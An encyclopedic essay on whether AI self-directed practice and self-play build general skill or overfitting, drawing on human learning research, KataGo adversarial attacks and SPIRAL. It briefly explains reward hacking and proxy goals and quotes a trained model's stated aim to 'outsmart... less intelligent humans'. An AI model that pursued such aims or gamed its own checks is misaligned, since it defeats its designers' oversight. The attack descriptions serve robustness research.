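# Whether self-directed practice in AI agents produces general skill or narrow overfitting

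## What self-directed practice is, and what would count as general skill

In artificial intelligence, self-directed practice is training in which the learner generates or selects its own tasks. Most AI systems learn from material that people picked for them, such as texts, labelled pictures and mathematics problems with an answer key. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups let language models, the programs behind chatbots, write their own exercises, attempt them and train on the results. One motive is cost, since few people can write hard and correct problems in large numbers. Another is the worry that a model that outgrows human problems would have little left to learn from them. It is an open question whether such a model also gets better at tasks it did not write, or only at its own exercises.

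In one round of this training, the model might write a short program that takes a list of numbers, throws away the negative ones, doubles the rest and adds them up. It then sets itself the puzzle of finding a list that makes the program return 20, and answers eight times. A second program runs the first one on each answer and finds that two of the eight return 20 (the list 3, 7 would work). A training procedure then makes the model a little more likely to give answers like those two and a little less likely to give answers like the other six, and the model writes another puzzle.

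This is reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a score, called the reward. Here the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it from the outcome alone, by comparing an answer with the right one or by running code against tests. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate worked answers from people or from a stronger model. Either method can start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing.

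Supervised fine-tuning requires people to supply tasks, reasoning and answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires only tasks and answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, described a system that needs neither, because the model writes puzzles about Python programs and Python computes the answers.

### The proposer-solver loop

Many of these systems have a proposer, which writes tasks, a solver, which attempts them, and a verifier, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. One model can play both proposer and solver. With a program as verifier, the loop runs like this:

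1. The proposer receives a request for a new task, often with a few of its earlier tasks attached and an instruction to write something different.
2. The verifier runs the proposed task. It discards tasks that crash and records what it needs to mark the rest.
3. The solver attempts each surviving task several times.
4. The verifier marks every attempt 1 or 0. The share of 1s is the solve rate.
5. Training pushes the solver towards the attempts that scored 1, and the proposer towards tasks whose solve rate suggests they are worth practising. The new tasks join the stock of old ones and the round starts again.

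In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain that a model can learn from a puzzle it wrote itself because setting and checking a task often takes far less computation than solving it. Running the program above from list to total is trivial, but working back from total to list takes some search. A model can therefore pose problems that it cannot yet solve reliably and still have every attempt marked accurately.

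Not every such problem is useful, and a widely used training rule, group relative policy optimization, shows why. It compares the attempts at one task with each other. In the form that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give for it, each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

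With two successes in eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training moves the model towards the successful attempts and away from the failed ones. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so training has no attempt to favour. A pupil who fails eight times can still read the worked solution, but the model gets only the marks for its own attempts.

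Designers therefore reward the proposer for tasks of middling difficulty. Yang and colleagues write a generic version of this reward as p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. Absolute Zero uses a different formula that is also zero when p is 0 or 1. The estimate of p is rough, though. If the solver can solve a task 5% of the time, it will still fail eight attempts in a row about two times in three, and the task will look impossible.

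A deeper problem is that a middling solve rate does not show that a task teaches anything. If a puzzle requires guessing a coin toss, its solve rate will stay near one half however much the solver practices. *CompassPlay* (2026) makes this point against the usual reward. Its own method rewards the proposer according to whether practice on a task would change the solver in the same direction as practice on a set of reference problems. In its coding experiments, those problems came from outside the loop.

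### How much the learner decides

The mildest form of self-direction is choosing among tasks that people supplied. Self-Evolving Curriculum, one of the systems Yang and colleagues survey, uses a bandit algorithm to favour the difficulty levels or problem types that currently produce the strongest training signal. Absolute Zero goes further by having the model write its own tasks, but Python, which the model cannot alter, checks the answers. The Self-Challenging system goes furthest, with the model writing both the tasks and the code that decides success.

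Some systems fall in between. R-Zero generates mathematics questions but has no program to supply the correct answers, so it treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct. A mistake that the solver makes consistently therefore earns full reward, even though no one wrote a faulty check. Other designs use outside material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists SPICE, which draws its questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few, which uses labelled examples both to guide the proposer and to train the solver.

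Yang and colleagues sort such methods into five levels according to what people still have to provide while training runs. At the lowest level, a person supplies an answer or judgement for every task. At the highest, the tasks, rewards and learner all change together, though people still set the broad goals and safety limits. Yang and colleagues note that a high level does not mean a system is capable or reliable.

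Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed the studies by field and found them concentrated in domains with automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics. Open-ended tasks, such as creative writing or generating scientific hypotheses, were largely unexplored. Transfer therefore matters in practice, because if models can practise only where a program can mark their answers, any benefit in other domains has to come from transfer.

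### Transfer, overfitting and a fair test

Transfer is a change in performance on tasks that the learner did not practise. Near transfer is to similar tasks and far transfer to dissimilar ones, with no sharp line between them. A learner overfits when it improves on the practised tasks but stays the same or gets worse on others that its designers wanted it to handle. A chess program that cannot play bridge has not overfitted if its designers only wanted it to play chess.

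*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a case of near transfer. Its model, OPT-Zero-8B, learned to express optimisation problems in code for one software package, Gurobi. Without further training, it also worked with three other tools and beat the listed rival models in every comparison. The transfer was near because only the interface changed, not the kind of problem. Some comparisons were also easy to win. With one of the new tools, one rival scored zero on all six problem sets and another never scored above 4.5.

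How general a result looks depends heavily on which test is reported. Suppose the model with the list puzzles trains for a week, and a copy trains for the same computing time on puzzles that people chose. The figures below are invented and give the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test set | Before training | After self-written practice | After practice on people's puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles from the model's own proposer | 40 | 75 | 52 |
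| Outsiders' puzzles in the same format, about text instead of numbers | 38 | 55 | 57 |
| School algebra in words | 50 | 52 | 58 |
| Questions about a rental contract | 61 | 57 | 61 |

Someone could accurately report only the top two rows and claim a large gain that extends to puzzles written by strangers, or accurately report only the bottom two and call the same run overfitting, at least if the designers wanted a general assistant.

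A fair test therefore needs tasks that come from outside the practice loop and are fixed before training starts, and some of them should be very different from the practice tasks. Results in the top row of the table provide almost no evidence of general skill, because the proposer's habits shape both the practice tasks and the test.

It also needs the last column. Suppose self-written practice had raised the algebra score from 50 to 58, and practice on puzzles written by people had raised it just as much. That would be transfer, but it would be no reason to let the model choose its own practice. Yang and colleagues ask for comparisons with equal computing effort for this sort of reason. They also cite work in which even random rewards raised some models' scores, so a gain after self-directed practice can have causes that have little to do with what the model practised.

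The remaining requirement is to check that the model did not already have the ability, for instance by giving the untrained model many more attempts. A base model may be able to solve an algebra problem but be marked wrong because it rambles or puts its answer in the wrong place. Training that fixes this is useful, but it is elicitation, which means it makes the model more reliable at using an ability it already had.

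### Three answers

The optimistic view is that self-set practice builds general skill. Zhao and colleagues hold this view because their model practised only on code puzzles it wrote itself, yet also improved at mathematics. Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, make a broader argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that systems must learn from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Investors are backing the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the value of Silver's start-up at $5 billion and described its plan as building superintelligence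 with the methods behind game-playing AI.

However, Silver and Sutton's views only partly support having a model practice on puzzles it writes itself, without outside feedback. They want rewards to come from the environment, and warn that an agent without such grounding becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. Sutton has since gone further, and he and his co-founder Khurram Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

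A more skeptical view is that practice mostly brings out abilities the model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. The paper shares four authors with *Absolute Zero*, including Andrew Zhao, so the two papers don't come from rival groups.

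Later work supports the same conclusion. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens (word fragments) of a base model's reply can bring its performance close to that of its trained counterpart. The base model therefore presumably had much of the ability already. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and the untrained model solved all of them within 64 tries.

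I would be wrong to treat this as settled for self-written practice.

Yue and colleagues studied models trained on problems that people had selected. A proposer that keeps shifting the difficulty might take a model further. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* itself concludes that longer training can add modest new reasoning, and the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues. Elicitation also has limits. *NeuReasoner* (2026) matched or exceeded trained models on arithmetic and code without any training, but it had trouble recovering decision making under uncertainty.

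Liu and colleagues make the clearest case that self-directed practice works only while something outside the model supplies new information and reliable checking. When one model acts as proposer, solver and verifier, all three roles draw on the same knowledge, and rearranging that knowledge can teach the model something but not indefinitely. In a small experiment with the kinds of task used in Absolute Zero, they estimated how much reusable structure each round of self-written puzzles contained. The amount fluctuated instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the puzzles collapsed into a few patterns. They call the experiment diagnostic and concede that their measure is new and not yet widely validated.

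Yu and colleagues show that gains also fade in a similar way when a system trains on its own guesses at the answers. A mathematics model's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds helped little or made it worse. They attribute this to errors accumulating in the guesses, which is a failure of checking. A shortage of new material is a separate problem. A Python interpreter can address the first problem by checking answers reliably, and a collection of documents can address the second by supplying new subject matter, but neither addresses both on its own.

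These answers can each be right about different runs. A short run might mostly draw out abilities the model already has, while a long one with a good verifier and fresh material might add new ones. The optimistic view would be less plausible if gains on outside tasks regularly vanished once the base model got enough attempts, or stopped whenever the supply of outside material did.

### What the practice does to goals

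A model can gain broad skill and use it in ways its designers did not intend, so whether practice also changes a system's goals is a separate question. Because reward depends only on results, training gives the intended goal no advantage over another goal that would earn the same reward on every practice task. The other goal is then a proxy goal, which fits the training tasks equally well but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. A learner that chooses its own tasks also affects which goals would earn different rewards during practice. If it writes the check that determines its reward, it may find ways to earn the reward that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

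The best-known warning sign comes from Absolute Zero. Zhao and colleagues noticed that one version, built on Llama-3.1-8B, occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they called an "uh-oh moment". Yu and colleagues fear that a loop could reinforce such patterns when no one supervises the intermediate reasoning. A single passage cannot show that this happened, because the same model might have written similar things before training. Finding out requires comparing its behaviour before and after training.

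## When practice transfers in people

For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether practice on one task carries over to others. One of their clearest cases is a student who practiced a single exercise, repeating lists of digits from memory. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes SF, an undergraduate of average memory who could at first repeat about 7 random digits in order. After 25 months and more than 250 hours in the laboratory, he could repeat about 80, four times the highest span anyone had recorded before. His span for letters stayed ordinary. When Chase and Ericsson tested him on consonants three months into the practice, he could repeat about six.

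An experimenter read the digits aloud, one per second. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. This rule keeps the success rate near one half, where the generic proposer reward also peaks. SF therefore had no say in which exercises he got, and his improvement came from how he chose to tackle them.

For four days SF rehearsed the sounds of the digits, as most people do, and on the fourth he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day the number of digits he could recall jumped, and he mentioned for the first time that he was turning digits into running times. SF was a very good long-distance runner. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile, so he had to remember one familiar idea instead of four unrelated digits. Later, he turned groups of digits that could not be times into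 ages or dates. To keep long lists in order, he gathered these groups into larger ones.

Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by controlling which digits appeared in the lists. With lists that contained no possible running times, his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7. It would probably have fallen further if he had not found ways around the restriction, such as remembering 564 as a time of 6:04 and noting the conversion. With lists made up only of running times, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5. His short-term memory did not seem to grow, since even after two years he never coded more than five digits as one unit.

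SF's practice lists were random, so he had not memorised them. What he learned worked on almost any digits but did not help him with strings of consonants. His method also worked for a second long-distance runner, who knew running times and increased his digit span after researchers told him to use it.

### Shared elements and missed analogies

An older theory predicts this pattern. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, studied whether exercises like those in schools improve attention in general. They had five people practise marking every word that contained both e and s, and tested them before and after on other letter pairs, misspelled words and capital As. Accuracy improved most clearly on the pairs s-p and e-r, which each share a letter with the practised pair, but accuracy on e-r got worse on pages with a different layout. Thorndike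 and Woodworth explained transfer by identical elements, components that both tasks share, such as noticing an s or moving the eyes along lines of a certain length.

One participant practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes. The time needed for a set amount of text fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the same person became slightly faster, but errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, and they used few participants and test pages of unequal difficulty. But they also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who had no practice in between. Those people still got 5% to 14% faster, so part of any apparent transfer in speed came from retaking the test.

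Two problems can also share the element that matters without the learner noticing. Gick and Holyoak studied this in 1980 with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, and only 8% of students found it unaided. Other students first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once, because a large force would set off mines. When they were told that the story might help, 76% of them solved the ray problem. When the general in the story only had to stage an impressive parade, 49% solved it.

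The remark that the story might help mattered a great deal. In another experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall. When Gick and Holyoak then mentioned that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 students solved the ray problem. Without that remark only 3 of 15 did, although they had recalled the story just as well. The groups are small, but the difference is far too large to attribute to chance. Most students without the hint knew the story they needed but did not use it. A low score on a far-transfer test can therefore mean that a learner failed to recognise that something they knew applied to the problem, and giving the hint is a form of elicitation.

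Gick and Holyoak also came close to testing self-directed practice. They gave 45 students the fortress problem without its ending and asked for solutions. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army among several roads, 9 (41%) went on to solve the ray problem, compared with 76% of students who had read the ready-made solution. One possible reason is that the students proposed about three solutions each and nobody told them which was good. Some seem to have carried over a bad one. Students who had sent the soldiers down a single road in successive groups often proposed spreading the rays out over time, which would harm the healthy tissue just as much as the tumour. The two percentages come from separate experiments, so the comparison is imperfect. But the students who solved the fortress problem themselves were, if anything, likely to be the better problem solvers, and they still solved the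 ray problem less often.

### Chess, music and memory drills

Many later researchers have tried to train general abilities directly. They usually report results as effect sizes, which give the difference between a trained group and a comparison group in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled experiments on children who learned chess or music, or practised working-memory tasks, which require holding information in mind while using it. The average effects on other cognitive and school skills were 0.34 for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

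These averages depend heavily on the comparison group. Some studies compared trained children with children who did nothing extra. Others used an active control group, which did a different activity and so experienced some of the same novelty and expectation of improvement.

| Training and what it was meant to improve | Effect against doing nothing extra | Effect against another activity |
|---|---|---|
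| Music, on other cognitive and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, on other cognitive and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

When training is compared with an active control group, near transfer remains but far transfer almost disappears. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect size was 0.10. Chess players outscore non-players on cognitive tests by about half a standard deviation, but Sala and Gobet think this is because more able people are more likely to take up chess and excel at it.

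Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. Average far transfer was 0.12 before correction. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more easily. No type of training stood out. They conclude that far transfer does not exist, but this goes somewhat further than the data, since the corrected figure for chess comes from three samples.

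Most of the underlying experiments were also too small to be informative alone. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of about 20 people per group, when a study would need about 175 to have a good chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3. Pooling helps but requires judgement about what to include. In *Near and far transfer* (2022), Bigand and Tillmann reanalysed the data on music and did find a significant benefit. They objected that the earlier analysis had excluded near-transfer results unevenly. If their own figure includes near transfer, the two analyses may conflict less than they seem to.

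The evidence fits the idea of identical elements fairly well. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that training had larger effects on other memory tasks the more those tasks resembled the practised one. But similarity may not be the whole explanation. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, point out that similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions, yet in some experiments practice on one task helped the other more than the reverse. In one experiment, practice at n-back, a task in which people must keep updating what they hold in mind, improved their processing of sentence structure more than practice with sentence structure improved their working memory. Fu and colleagues caution that single experiments of this kind are often too small to be reliable. One explanation they consider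 is that a demanding task exercises everything an easier one needs, but not the other way round. If that is right, a curriculum of demanding tasks could transfer better than a curriculum of simple tasks that resemble the target task just as closely.

### Twenty years after ten sessions

The strongest candidate for an exception is ACTIVE, an American trial that enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to no training. The speed training had people find things on a computer screen in less and less time, and it got harder as they improved. Each course had up to ten sessions over five to six weeks. A random subset of those who completed at least eight sessions could attend booster sessions 11 and 35 months after the start.

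In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) matched 2,021 of the participants to medical insurance records. Within 20 years, 48.7% of the untrained group had a dementia diagnosis, compared with 44% to 45% of each trained group, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement, *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026), leads with a narrower result, that people who had speed training with boosters were diagnosed at a rate 25% lower than the untrained group (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%). Speed training without boosters made no difference.

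Part of that 25% could reflect diligence, because only people diligent enough to finish most of the course could get boosters, and the untrained group had passed no such filter. A fairer comparison is within the speed group, between people randomly offered boosters and people randomly denied them. The rate was 19% lower among those offered boosters, right at the edge of statistical significance. Coe and colleagues tested several combinations of training and boosters, which makes one positive result by chance more likely. Their public registration of the analysis left out the boosters by oversight, although the trial's design had included them from the start. One of the twelve authors owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The effect may well be real, but confirming it as an exception to Gobet and Sala's conclusion would take another trial.

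Coe and colleagues suggest that speed training did better because it adapted to each person, while the memory and reasoning courses taught explicit strategies. The courses differed in many other ways, so the trial cannot show whether this explanation is correct. Computerised training has not shown lasting far transfer among people who already had mild cognitive impairment. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled five trials and estimated the effect at 0.02.

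### What helps, and what learners think helps

Comparing examples is a partial remedy for missed analogies. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), students were more likely to transfer a solution after reading two different stories that used it and describing what the stories had in common. With only one story about soldiers converging from several sides, a reader cannot easily tell whether the soldiers matter or only the convergence. A second story with different details makes this clearer. The comparison also seems to matter in itself. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation strategies to novices, and those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied two cases separately.

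The order of practice also matters. In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by twelve artists, with some artists' works grouped in blocks and the others' mixed together, or interleaved. People were better at identifying who had painted a new picture when that artist's works had been interleaved. Yet most rated blocks as more effective, even after a test on which they had done better with interleaving. Blocked practice probably feels easier at the time. If so, a learner who chose exercises by how well practice seemed to be going would choose the worse schedule.

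Studies of motor skills have directly tested whether letting learners choose helps. In a typical experiment, one group decides something about its own practice, such as when to get feedback, and each member of a second group receives the schedule that someone in the first group chose, so the groups differ only in whether they had a choice. *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature* (McKay et al., 2022) found an average effect size of 0.44 in favour of choosing on later tests of the practised skill. After correction for selective publication, it was about 0.11, which McKay and colleagues did not consider clearly different from zero. Learners mostly chose details of practice rather than which skill to practise, so the results are weak evidence about the value of choosing tasks well, but they do weaken the case that choosing is beneficial in itself.

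Feedback has to be accurate, and learners can come to depend on it. In a 1901 experiment, people estimated the areas of shapes and learned the true area after each guess. They improved quickly, but only part of the improvement carried over to estimates made without feedback.

### Four conditions to test on machines

These findings suggest four conditions for transfer. Researchers can test each one by changing one feature of a model's training and comparing how equal-effort runs perform on tasks outside that training.

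1. The practice tasks and the outside tasks share structure. Researchers should say in advance which step the tasks have in common, because almost any two tasks share something in hindsight. Outside tasks that need the step should then improve more than equally hard ones that do not.
2. The practice tasks vary in everything except that structure. A model that trains on many kinds of puzzle should beat a copy that trains on the same number of puzzles of one kind. Self-written tasks tend to grow alike, so a run can meet this condition early on and fail it later.
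3. The feedback is honest, meaning that an attempt earns a good mark only if it really succeeded. Researchers can falsify a known share of the marks and see how far scores on outside tasks fall. The final test should give the model no marks at all.
4. The chooser of tasks is good at choosing. The model's own choices should beat random choices from the same pool. If they work because they fit its current weaknesses, they should also help it more than they help a second model that receives the same tasks in the same order.

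The outside tasks should come both with and without a hint that the practice is relevant. If the model succeeds only with the hint, it has learned something general but does not recognise when to use it.

The comparison with people may fail in several places. "Near" and "far" are human judgements, and a language model that has read about almost everything may find common elements in tasks that look unrelated to a psychologist. Practising one task is also more likely to affect distant tasks in a model than in a person. After SF's digit practice, his letter span was about what one would expect without the practice, but training a neural network changes connections it also uses for many other tasks, so it can improve or damage other abilities.

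A model can also attempt millions of tasks, while ACTIVE's participants had at most 18 sessions, so the null results from short courses for people may not apply to models. But SF's skill did not transfer even after 250 hours of practice, which suggests that more practice alone may not be enough.

Active control groups were originally meant to account for people's expectations that training would help them, which models don't have. Researchers still need comparison runs for models because elicitation alone can raise their scores. They can run these comparisons much more cleanly on models than on people, because they can copy a model before it has practised anything and give each copy a different curriculum. Chase and Ericsson could not restart SF's training from the same point with letters instead of digits.

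## Practice against oneself in games: Go programs and SPIRAL

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or a copy of itself. Nobody has to write exercises, because each side's moves set problems for the other and the rules decide who won. The opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the practice never becomes too easy. Go programs that learned this way became much stronger than any human player, but in 2022 researchers found a simple way to beat them. In 2025, language models that practised small games against themselves got better at mathematics.

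### A hole in superhuman play

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the game is judging which groups are safe from capture.

KataGo, a free Go program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these to look several moves ahead. After each game against itself, training adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search favoured and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then guides the next search. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

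In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as in Go, no opponent can exploit a player who follows such a strategy. This gave some reason to expect that self-play would leave no serious weaknesses, but real training visits only a tiny share of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions.

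Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

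The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary. The new one won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Even with ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took a lot of computing, about 14% as much as training KataGo, but it plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it.

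The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when the ring can no longer be saved.

People can copy the method. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the attack, as an amateur player. He learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

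### Why self-play missed it

KataGo's practice games almost never contained the critical position, a large ring whose safety is in doubt. In the online discussion *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that such rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings are common, so the network learns to handle them. Large ones would probably require a more complicated method, and because the network learns from average results, it gains almost nothing by learning that method.

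Self-play is also poor at correcting this kind of mistake. Both players use the same network, so when one builds a ring and wrongly rates it as safe, the other rates it as safe too and is likely to attack elsewhere. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm the rating. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and lead the program to settle into a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

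Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary, which had not trained against them, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two more superhuman programs that learned by self-play. These win rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs.

### Attempts to close it

From December 2022, KataGo's team started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

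Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, after about another year of practice on ring positions. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the program kept meeting new attacks. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of network. They then trained new attackers against each one.

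| Program under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | A different ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

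In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people find these variations no harder to handle than the original.

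The transformer program was also vulnerable, which counts against Wu's suspicion that the problem lay in KataGo's usual type of network. Wu thought such a network might learn to judge groups from local patterns that do not extend to large rings. Given the transformer result, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, although they do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. The nine-round defence is a reason to take that general weakness seriously. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against a frozen attacker, so it had plenty of practice with rings. It learned to beat the attackers it had met, but this did not carry over to slightly different rings. A shortage of practice cannot fully explain this failure of very near transfer.

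Self-play does not leave large weaknesses in every game. *GARIP* (2026) reports tests in several smaller games, where researchers trained new opponents against frozen programs. Plain self-play left programs more exploitable in games where strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a board game without this pattern, it produced the program hardest to exploit. But *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that self-play programs were brittle even in games as small as three-card Kuhn poker when an opponent could take away chosen moves. Longer training did not help them recover.

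### Small games for a language model

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also used Kuhn poker, as one of three games in which language models practised against themselves. The games were a means of improving the models' general reasoning. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Either player may bet another chip, and the other must then match the bet or fold. The other two games were noughts and crosses and a negotiation game in which two players trade goods, such as wood and gold, that each values differently.

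A single model plays both sides. On each turn, it reads a description of the game so far and an instruction specifying which player it is, then writes out some reasoning and names a move. Rewards come only at the end of the game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The game is zero-sum because the two rewards always add up to zero.

Training makes all of a player's responses in a game more or less likely, depending on how that player's reward compares with a baseline, the average it could have expected:

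advantage = reward − baseline for this game and this role

baseline = 0.95 × previous baseline + 0.05 × latest reward

The model needs a separate baseline for each role because winning may be easier in one role than in the other. A shared baseline would not correct for this, because the two players' rewards always average zero. By the end of training, the player who moved first won 62.4% of games. If that were the rate in a single game without draws, the baselines would be about +0.25 for the first player and −0.25 for the second. A win would then count for 0.75 when the model moved first and 1.25 when it moved second.

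Without the separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it only named a move such as "bet". Its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of 400. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to large random swings in the training signal, which pushed the model into a degenerate way of playing. With separate baselines, the model kept writing out its reasoning and its scores rose.

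### What the games did for mathematics

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. The table shows its average score on eight reasoning tests, six of them in mathematics, after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play, noughts and crosses only | 41.3 |
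| Self-play, negotiation only | 40.0 |
| Imitation of 25,000 expert games | 39.7 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |

The 10.5-point gain from self-play is far transfer by ordinary standards. Repeating the experiment with three random starting points changed the result by only about half a point. Practicing mathematics directly did only slightly better. Poker alone produced almost all of the gain, so the variety of games contributed little.

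Imitating expert games produced more than half the gain that self-play did. These games came from a larger Qwen model playing against itself, and the small model learned to copy the winning side. Doubling the number of expert games did not help, which suggests that self-play adds something imitation lacks. But much of the benefit seems to come from learning to reason about games, by either method.

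Among the other models, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0, from 23.9 to 25.9. Qwen models often gain more than Llama models from reinforcement learning, but this comparison is also between an instruction-tuned Llama model and Qwen base models. An instruction-tuned Qwen model also gained only one or two points.

Training against either fixed opponent left the model worse at reasoning than no training at all. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed opponent has fixed weaknesses, which the model learns to exploit without reasoning any better. The model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Under self-play, it kept winning about half its games against a slightly older version of itself.

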